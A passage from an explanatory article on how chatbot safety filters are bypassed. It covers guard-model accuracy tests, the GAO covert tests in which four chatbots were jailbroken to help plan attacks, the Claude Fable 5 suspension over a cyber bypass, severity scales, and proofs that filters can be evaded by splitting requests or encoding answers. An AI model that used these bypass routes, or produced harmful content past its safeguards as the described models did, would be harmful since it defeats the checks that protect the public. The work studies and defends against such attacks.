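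The operator's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and classified 12.5% as safe. The remaining 38% presumably produced no verdict that Young's software could read. The filter stops 87.5% of the harmful prompts if the chatbot blocks messages without a readable verdict, but only about half if it lets them through. Blocking them would also raise the share of harmless messages blocked from about 26% to 34%.

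Some of these verdicts were missing because the guard model wrote a substantive reply to the prompt instead of classifying it. The Granite model did this in 11.1% of its responses, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. Young considers this especially dangerous because a safety tool was producing the harmful content itself. In most products, though, users never see the guard model's output, so the practical result would be a missing verdict. The danger is greater if a developer displays the guard model's explanations or passes them to another program.

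The template, meaning the instructions that surround the message, also affects a filter's accuracy. Young ran five of the models with seven templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by 1 percentage point, but the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. An operator who copies a template from another product could therefore weaken a filter without noticing.

A larger guard model isn't necessarily harder to get past. In both Google's and Meta's families, the smaller model had higher overall accuracy. The 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9%, against 48.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the smaller version wrongly flagged 36% of harmless messages, compared with 3% for the larger one, so much of its advantage came from flagging more messages, whether harmful or not. Google's ShieldGemma-2B is a better example because it caught 44.9% of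 harmful prompts, against 32.2% for the 9-billion-parameter version, and was only slightly worse on harmless ones.

### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them plan attacks. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, describes the results. The investigators chose the four most-used platforms. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb attack intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm.

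Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users. All four platforms applied some safeguards, such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these with what GAO calls common techniques, and each platform produced usable information in less than 12 hours. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

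GAO withheld the prompts and didn't say which company's product gave which result. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The companies have since released newer models.

MeriTalk (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the plans themselves, combining the platforms' responses with outside sources and their own experience, so the 12 hours shouldn't be read as the time it takes to plan an attack from nothing. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms made it possible to put it together in hours rather than weeks or months.

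GAO acknowledges that its tests captured a single point in time and included too few trials for statistical significance. The scenarios also differed between platforms, so the results can't show which platform was easiest to get past. GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. According to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one proposed date didn't match a scheduled event, and other responses included inaccurate maps.

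GAO succeeded in all four tests. If only half of such efforts succeeded, and the tests were independent, the chance of four successes would be about 6%. These safeguards therefore probably would not have stopped most people who tried with similar skill and patience, at least on these subjects. The tests don't measure how many ordinary users have that skill.

### The companies' replies

Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group using ordinary internet searches, so its tests couldn't measure how much the chatbots helped. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. The objection is fair when assessing danger, but it matters less when assessing whether users can get past a safeguard, since the platforms had refused some of the requests and then supplied the information anyway.

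Google said that the tests involved earlier models and that it had continued to improve its safeguards. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, also said it had strengthened its protections. It added that its moderation varies between accounts and that it considers paid US accounts like GAO's lower risk than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). A test from one type of account may therefore be a poor guide to the safeguards on another.

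OpenAI gave the most detailed response. It complained that GAO didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. It also took the requests that had produced 325 responses and reran them on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that OpenAI had found three of ChatGPT's original responses fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts that led to them. OpenAI ran this check itself, and GAO's report includes no independent verification.

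If those three responses were among the 325, the failure rate by OpenAI's own standard was about 0.9%, close to the 1% in the worked example above. GAO maintains that ChatGPT ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. The two accounts are compatible because an attacker may need only a few failures, and several answers that each comply with a company's policy can also be useful in combination.

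Rerunning old requests is a weak test of a new safeguard. GAO's investigators wrote those requests in response to the older model's answers, and they would have changed their approach if Astra had refused. The rerun suggests that someone copying the old prompts would have less success. Investigators would have to start again with the new model, adapting as they went, to find out how much longer a fresh attempt would take.

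One of the companies told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts given to its product, about a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. Kevin Walsh, who led the work at GAO, accepted that the safeguards seemed to work most of the time, but the investigators still got the information they wanted.

These tests covered whole products, so they can't show how well any filter worked. A product may combine trained refusals, input and output checks, and account monitoring. An answer gets through only if all of them fail to stop it in time, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether a filter missed the request or there was no filter for that subject. OpenAI's published two-stage filters, for example, cover biology and cybersecurity, while GAO asked about bombs and physical attacks on the grid.

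### Expert hours on successive models

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which also cover whole products, the difficulty of getting past the safeguards varies enormously by subject. Davies reports roughly how long his team took to find universal bypasses.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model on different subjects | 10 minutes (other harmful subjects) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
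| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (first row), which covers models released up to October 2025, is the source of a widely quoted 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to bypass two models released six months apart. According to the report, this difference applies only to certain categories of malicious request. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

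The 40-fold increase is real progress, but part of it may come from the developer blocking known attacks, which is easier than making new ones hard to find. The institute's team got past the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it. For the second model, the team presumably had to develop something new. The comparison also involves only two models, which the institute doesn't name.

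Seven hours is about one working day for a specialist, which is a serious obstacle for someone who is merely curious but not for a well-funded group. These testers had been doing this work for two years, and a beginner might take far longer or give up. If a specialist published the method, a beginner could use it immediately, until the developer blocked it. The institute instead reports what it finds to the developers, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and helps fix the problems.

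The second row of the table helps explain why published accounts of safeguards seem to contradict one another. A laboratory that concentrates on the few subjects it considers most dangerous can truthfully report that experts needed hours to get past its protections on biology, while users post other harmful output from the same model within minutes of its release. GAO's results are also consistent with the institute's longer times, because GAO didn't ask about biology.

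Davies attributes the improvement to this targeted effort, including separate classifiers and additional training, rather than to more intelligent models. His evidence comes from a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models. More capable models resisted slightly better, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). An operator therefore can't expect a more capable model alone to make a chatbot much harder to manipulate.

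Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Someone who controls the computer can change the model and leave out any separate filter. The longer times in the table are possible only because users of a closed model have to send their messages through the developer's system.

Davies reports that each time defenders made progress, his team found more sophisticated attacks, and he expects this to continue. Even if the figure stayed at seven hours from one year to the next, the safeguard could have become much stronger, because the testers had improved too.

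### From blocklists to the best-defended systems

A blocklist is the easiest filter to get past, and people often do it by accident, like the bank customer who asks about an index fund. Someone whose message is blocked can usually get it through by rewording it, which takes no technical knowledge. Even if the operator adds many more words to the list, the user needs to find only one phrase that isn't on it.

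Off-the-shelf guard models are harder to get past, but they vary widely. On Young's public prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B missed almost four in five harmful messages, while Qwen3Guard missed about one in ten. On the new prompts, none of the models whose results Young breaks down caught much more than half. A user with some imagination should expect to get past most of them in a few tries. Operators can't tell from a published score how well their own filter would work, so they should test it on prompts that have never been on the internet.

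Experts can need hours to get past the best-defended laboratory systems on the subjects their developers care about most, but may need only minutes on other subjects. These times can't be compared directly with the figures for guard models, because the institute timed experts against complete products, while Young sent single messages to guard models on their own. The laboratories' systems may do better partly because their models are trained to refuse.

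A bank that rents one of these systems gets the laboratory's protection against biological misuse, which the bank's customers are unlikely to test. Its ban on investment advice depends instead on the filter the bank has chosen, which will often be a short definition typed into a form.

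## How serious is a given bypass?

Success rates and expert hours measure how easily someone can get past a filter, not how much harm could result. If a customer tricks the bank's assistant into explaining what a share is, the bank has little to worry about. It would be worse if the assistant recommended that she put her savings into one company, and worse still if a phrase made it recommend investments to anyone who typed it. People call all of these bypasses. In June 2026, a disagreement over how serious one bypass was took a leading AI model off the market for almost three weeks.

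### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* said the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow".

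Besides the biology filter, those safeguards included a broad cybersecurity filter. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal bypass, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have found a bypass, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

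A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had much greater consequences. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might use to break into a system. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing them under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

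The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in routine programming work. That figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't indicate how well the filter would stop a different one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

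### What the cyber filter should block

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber filter is meant to block. The list has four classes.

| Class | Example | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's network, at its request, to test its defences | Block until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking |
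| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services that a company makes visible on the public internet | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Finding out why a program crashes | Allow, apart from occasional false positives |

Prohibited tasks help attackers far more than defenders. Some, such as hiding a program from antivirus software, are also regular work for defenders, but Anthropic blocks them anyway because they are common in real attacks. High-risk dual-use tasks are part of a security professional's daily work, and a legitimate request differs from a criminal one only in who is asking and whether they are authorized. The filter can't determine either from the text, as with the nurse and the poisoner.

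Searching for vulnerabilities can fall into either dual-use class. Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other widely available models can find it, and high-risk if they can't. This policy is sensible but hard for a filter to apply, because a request to check a program for flaws is worded the same whether the flaws are obvious or would take an expert weeks to find, and nobody knows which until the model has looked. An output check has more information, but it would still have to judge how difficult the discovery was. This difficulty may be one reason Anthropic chose such a large safety margin.

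In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that reduces blocking for security professionals whose identity it has verified. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) includes Anthropic's results on how much the filter blocks. Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each.

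| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access, for work such as analysing malware | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, which adds authorised test attacks | 0 | 34 |

The only reported difference was the filter's settings. On these tasks, removing the filter completely could therefore raise an attacker's successes from zero to about 34 in 50. A partial bypass would probably help much less, since the filter in the middle row let some requests through but still stopped most of the operations before they finished.

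### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic divides bypasses into three categories. A minor bypass gets an answer that the filter blocks only as part of its safety margin, so the answer is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful bypass allows one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal bypass allows a whole class of harmful behaviours. In the bank example, getting the chatbot to explain what a share is would be a minor bypass. Getting the single recommendation would be a narrow one, and the phrase that works for anyone's investment question would be a universal one.

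When a filter blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, more of its bypasses are minor. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 kinds of request, of which 100 are harmful. If each bypass unlocked one kind at random, nine out of ten bypasses would be minor. Attackers don't choose at random, but the less harmful requests are probably also the easiest to get through. The number of reported bypasses is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

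These categories combine how harmful the unlocked answers are with how many kinds of answer the technique unlocks, which are separate questions. A technique that unlocked everything in the safety margin and nothing beyond it would be broad but harmless. A narrow bypass can be serious if the one thing it unlocks is a working attack on a hospital. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited bypasses in high-risk fields are still dangerous, and cites the Fable 5 shutdown. The principle is right, but the shutdown is evidence of how strongly a government may react, not of how dangerous the bypass was.

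### The dispute over Amazon's report

Anthropic mainly argues that Amazon's researchers could have got the same results without Fable 5. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic concludes that the bypass was minor and reached only the safety margin. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* warned that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, releases of new frontier models would essentially stop.

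Anthropic's list makes the conclusion about the safety margin less certain. The list puts exploit development in the high-risk class, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The demonstration may have been harmless, since even a small model could write it, but it appears to belong to a class that the filter was supposed to block. Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities in its statement of 12 June.

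The comparison with weaker models also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is built on the same model. If the technique had also worked on programs whose flaws weaker models miss, it would have been much more serious. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but neither of its accounts describes a test on harder programs.

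The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, its letter gave no details of the threat. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, the model behind the filter matters more than the particular answers that got past it, and any sign that the filter can fail is alarming. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government wouldn't have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

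Some outsiders sided with Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to what the report contained, and that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also considers the bypass minor at most, but admits knowing very little about the details.

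The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. By Anthropic's summary, CAISI's researchers agree that both versions, taken as a whole, are "extraordinarily strong". This doesn't confirm the 99% figure. It also doesn't settle how serious Amazon's technique was, since a strong filter can still have a serious gap.

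*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, provides more independent evidence. FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models and found no reliable bypass of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found hundreds of bypasses for the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and broke each for under $300. FAR.AI published these results four weeks after Fable 5 returned, so they may not apply to the filter that Amazon tested. A model that withstands one set of attacks may also still be vulnerable to another. For example, AI Frontiers reports that a bypass got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

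If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, its new classifier may have changed little in practice. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when Fable 5 returned. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A bypass's level depends on its scores on four axes.

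| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
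| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who knows about cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the user needs to know about prompting language models. A technique that few people can operate might still produce output that would impress a security expert, so it would score high for gain and low for ease.

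The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, drawn from common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

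Because the scale adds the scores, very different bypasses can get the same total. A technique that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other axes totals 7, and so does one that scores 4 for gain and 1 on each of the others. The first gives a slight advantage to almost anyone, while the second gives a large advantage to the few people who can find and use it. An intelligence agency would probably worry more about the second, and a company that deals with thousands of petty criminals might worry more about the first.

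Assessors can raise the provisional level at their discretion, but they can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem, or if the technique became more dangerous when combined with another. This rule prevents a developer from calculating a high score and then arguing that the bypass isn't so bad in practice.

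To illustrate capability gain, Anthropic imagines someone bypassing a model's safeguards and getting it to find Log4Shell. This is a real vulnerability in Log4j, a component that a huge number of programs use to keep records of their activity.

If a bypass had made a model identify the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before it was public, the bypass would have been severe. The capability gain would have been large, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find the flaw. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same technique producing the same answer from the same model would give an attacker no capability gain. The assessor would rate the bypass CJS-0 without considering whether the technique was public or easy to use.

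The floor stops anyone from lowering a score at their discretion, but the score can still fall over time because assessors measure capability gain against the tools available when they do the scoring. If a developer left a serious bypass unfixed for a year, a new assessment might rate it as informational because other models had caught up.

### Who sets the baseline?

The severity of a bypass depends on what attackers can already do without it, and a single release by another company can raise that baseline. For example, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed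 against Claude models with safeguards.

Before GLM-5.3 came out, a bypass that unlocked this ability in Fable 5 could have scored high for capability gain. The same bypass would probably score much lower now, and perhaps zero if GLM-5.3 can do the job equally well, even though Fable 5 has not changed.

A developer deciding which problem to fix first can reasonably prioritize bypasses that give an attacker something new. An attacker who can download GLM-5.3 gains little from a difficult bypass of another model that leads to the same result.

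But the reasoning can fail when several companies use it at once. Suppose three companies each run a closed model with the same weakness, and no other tool offers the same capability. Each company can score its own weakness as zero by pointing to the other two. If all three fixed the problem, attackers would lose the capability, yet the scale gives none of them a reason to fix it. An open-weight model is different because people who have downloaded it can keep using it whatever its developer does later.

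A stricter baseline would therefore count only tools that nobody can withdraw. The Amazon report would probably still score low, because Kimi K2.7 is an open model and Anthropic found that it could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. The stricter baseline would matter more if the only comparable models were closed.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar scale with a moving baseline. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* describes this Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores four similar properties from 0 to 3. Capability gain limits how much the other scores can raise or lower the result, so a weak but convenient technique should be less likely to match a powerful one. A capability gain of 3 means the model performs about as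 well as it would without any safeguards.

The forum stresses that developers should handle a bypass rated zero through their ordinary policies and security procedures, since it may still be harmful. The forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

### Developers grading their own failures

A developer that rates a bypass of its own model has an interest in a low score, because a high one might bring bad publicity, urgent work or, as happened to Anthropic, a government order. The rule that discretion can only raise a score doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because much of the judgement comes earlier. The developer has to decide which models to compare, how many attempts to give them and whether their answers are equivalent. If it decides that the capability gain is zero, the assessment ends before the other axes can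 add to the score.

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests, classified the bypass as minor and reported CAISI's opinion. It disclosed which models it used, but an outsider would also need Amazon's report and the model's answers to repeat the comparison, and few people have both.

People who report bypasses can have the opposite incentive, since a more serious finding may bring them more recognition. A researcher who publishes a technique also raises its discoverability score, while one who tells only the developer can keep it at zero. Publishing does increase the risk, but a developer that gives an unpublished technique a zero is assuming that nobody else will find it.

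These biases would be easier to spot if the developer, the person who found the bypass and a government evaluator scored it separately, especially if they published their reasons for each axis. Anthropic and the government might still have disagreed about Amazon's report, but it would have been clearer that Anthropic was rating the answers the researchers obtained, while the official who spoke to Axios was concerned about what the model could do if the filter failed. Anthropic has promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify them quickly of significant bypasses, which would help them score bypasses independently.

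## Can a filter be made impossible to bypass?

A filter that blocks every message cannot be bypassed, and Fable 5's original biology filter went some way in that direction. A bank could also prevent bypasses by limiting its assistant to a fixed menu of questions with approved answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar arrangement, in which the language model works like a large lookup table. It is harder to stop every banned request while letting people ask ordinary questions in their own words.

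### Context outside the message

Suppose a bank has banned its chatbot from giving investment advice, and a customer wants to know which of the bank's funds to buy. She asks what each fund charges per year, which funds hold mostly bonds, how far each one fell in its worst year, and how people close to retirement usually divide their savings. The bank allows all of these questions. The answers leave only one fund that suits her, but neither she nor the chatbot has written anything that the filter should have flagged.

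A single harmless message can also complete an exchange that began outside the chat. If the customer's brother has told her to buy whichever of two funds is cheaper, she only needs to ask the chatbot what each fund charges, and the filter has no access to what her brother said.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that users can collect the permitted parts of a banned text in separate conversations and then assemble them. They show that a user could extract any text one bit (a single yes or no) at a time, even if the filter permits only two answers. Choosing one fund out of 32 takes five bits, since 2⁵ = 32. This method assumes that the model reliably follows elaborate instructions and that no filter blocks them.

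The user also has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user who gets a model to print a secret text one letter at a time learns nothing, because they must already know the text to ask for the right letters. The bank's customer succeeded because she knew that charges and risk matter. A beginner would have had more trouble, although the assistant might have explained how people compare funds if asked.

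This argument is weaker if the filter can see the customer's other conversations. A filter that checks everything asked from one account could detect the pattern. But it would have to decide whether a dozen questions about funds amount to a request for advice, and a careful customer who is only comparing products might ask the same dozen. It would also miss anything the customer asks another company's chatbot. Storing the conversations has drawbacks too. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study and counter bypasses, and acknowledges that this carries "real costs" with customers.

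Part of the argument from context can be proved. If the nurse and the poisoner send identical text and the policy bans only the poisoner's message, a filter that receives only the text must be wrong about one of them, however good the classifier is.

The proof doesn't apply if the policy bans a text regardless of who sends it. Under such a policy, the customer who used published charges to work out which fund to buy hasn't bypassed anything. Such a policy is probably good enough for a bank that mainly wants to avoid liability for bad advice, but it isn't enough for a laboratory that worries about what someone could do with all the answers combined.

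### A filter weaker than the model

Anthropic describes its classifiers as "smaller" AI systems than the models they protect. A filter that checks every message has to use little computing power, so the model may be able to interpret some texts that the filter can't. An everyday example is a filter trained only on English that guards a model that can also process Polish.

The operator can fix that example with more training. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no amount of training would be enough. Their main theorem covers filters that check prompts, sit outside the model and run much faster than it does. The filter's developers can send the model as many test prompts as they like, but the theorem applies only if the finished filter lacks full access to the model's internal workings and lets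 through nearly all the harmless prompts from some varied source.

Ball and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no filter of this kind can distinguish from harmless ones. The filter flags almost exactly the same share of both, so if it flags 1% of the harmless prompts, its recall on the harmful ones is about 1%. Lowering the threshold to add a safety margin doesn't help, because raising recall to 90% would also block about 90% of the harmless prompts.

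The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These problems are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computing to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have good candidates, but nobody has proved that the candidates are as hard as they seem. Ball and colleagues also prove results for stronger filters, each of which needs a special setting.

| What the filter checks | How powerful the filter can be | Special setting | Unproved assumption |
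|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the model | None | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | Any filter fast enough to be practical | The model and the attacker share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Prompts | Any filter fast enough to be practical | The model has a public key, which the attacker uses | Public-key encryption is possible |
| Answers | Can use more computing than the model | Neither the model nor the filter can measure harm directly | Time-lock puzzles exist |

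Most computer security relies on similar assumptions, though Pimpale (2026) warns in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that mathematics done with AI might break public-key encryption.

The main theorem doesn't establish whether any chatbot in use is like the model in the proof. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses that look contrived have led to real attacks before, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs running on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. That is a fair warning, but one example doesn't show how likely an attack like this is on chatbots. The proof also covers only specially constructed models, so it doesn't establish their broader conclusion that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment.

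The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as capable as the model, but such a filter uses far more computing than a small one. If the model uses 100 units of computing per reply, a small filter might add 1 unit, while an equally capable one would add about 100. Ball and colleagues also ask why anyone with a trustworthy filter that capable would still use the untrusted model, and who would check the filter. These are good questions when nobody trusts the model, but they matter less to a bank, which might reasonably trust one copy of a model to answer customers and another to check the answers.

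A cascade, in which a fast check selects the messages that a more capable filter examines, doesn't avoid the trade-off between computation and detection. Suppose the fast check passes on 5% of harmless messages. If it can't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones, it also passes on only about 5% of the harmful ones, and the capable filter never receives the rest.

Detectors that use the model's activations, like OpenAI's, are a more promising approach because they need little extra computing. A newer version of Anthropic's classifiers uses one to screen all traffic. The theorem about external filters doesn't cover these detectors, and Glukhov and colleagues exclude them from their analysis. Those exclusions don't make them secure, and Anthropic acknowledges that its system still has vulnerabilities.

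### Judging what a program will do

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that filters are subject to the limits of computability, meaning what any computer program can work out. This applies most directly when a chatbot writes programs and the policy bans some of them for what they do. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general method can determine whether a program's behaviour has a particular property, unless every program has the property or none does.

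*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that is easy to adapt to the bank. Suppose a customer asks the assistant for a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and prints "Buy gold" if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. It remains unproven, with no counterexample found below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program gives investment advice only if the conjecture is false, so a filter can't determine whether the program breaks the bank's rule without settling an open problem. Blocking the program anyway would be a false positive if the conjecture is true.

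No filter can judge every program correctly, because someone can always write a program that contradicts the filter's verdict. The program runs a copy of the filter on the program's own code, prints "Buy gold" if the verdict is "allowed", and prints nothing if the verdict is "banned", so either verdict is wrong.

Rice's theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues admit that it "does not technically apply" to real ones. Pérez-Acle's preprint works out how much difference this makes. If every program has to stop after a certain number of steps, a filter can always reach the right verdict by running the program for that long. But a filter that is always right must spend nearly that long on some programs, and it needs about as much memory as the programs it judges. The number of steps can be enormous, because even 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or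 about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Ordinary programs rarely cause this difficulty. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden action. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. The share missed fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. With 128 steps, the test missed no unsafe programs of any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". But attackers don't write programs at random, so these figures don't show how well the test would work against them.

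A filter can still guarantee that it never allows a forbidden program if it approves only programs of a few simple, recognisable kinds, but it will then reject many safe ones. In Pérez-Acle's tests on very small simulated machines, the simplest such rule approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

These limits matter much more for a cybersecurity filter, which may have to judge code, than for a bank's topic filter. The bank's filter can recognise that "Which shares should I buy?" is about investing without predicting what any program will do.

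### Answers in disguise

Because Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real chatbots, Glukhov and colleagues prove a separate result for answers of limited length. They assume the model can rewrite its answer using any reversible rule the user gives it, such as a cipher, and that the filter checks only the rewritten answer. They also count a rewritten answer as banned if the original is banned and the user can recover it. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a rewritten version of a banned one, so a filter that judges answers by their meaning would have to permit every answer or none.

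The assumptions are demanding. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they follow complicated rules, although tools that run code can help. The strict result also doesn't cover a filter that checks the user's instructions as well as the answer. The weakest assumption is that a filter must treat an answer as banned because it could be disguising banned content. Practically every answer that looks like a list of opening hours is one, so a filter doesn't have to block them all because any of them might be in code.

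### A proof based on Gödel's theorem

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev's proof treats a chatbot's guardrails as the set of rules.

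The proof doesn't seem to establish this. Vassilev shows that a certain statement is unprovable, namely that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than some number n. But a filter can flag a prompt without proving such a statement. For example, a blocklist that contains "gold" flags every prompt with that word in it, however long the shortest program that outputs the prompt is. The unprovability of the statement therefore doesn't by itself imply that a prompt can bypass the filter. The conclusion also can't hold for every finite set of guardrails, since a filter that blocks everything is finite and can't be bypassed. It may well be true of useful filters, but that would need a different proof.

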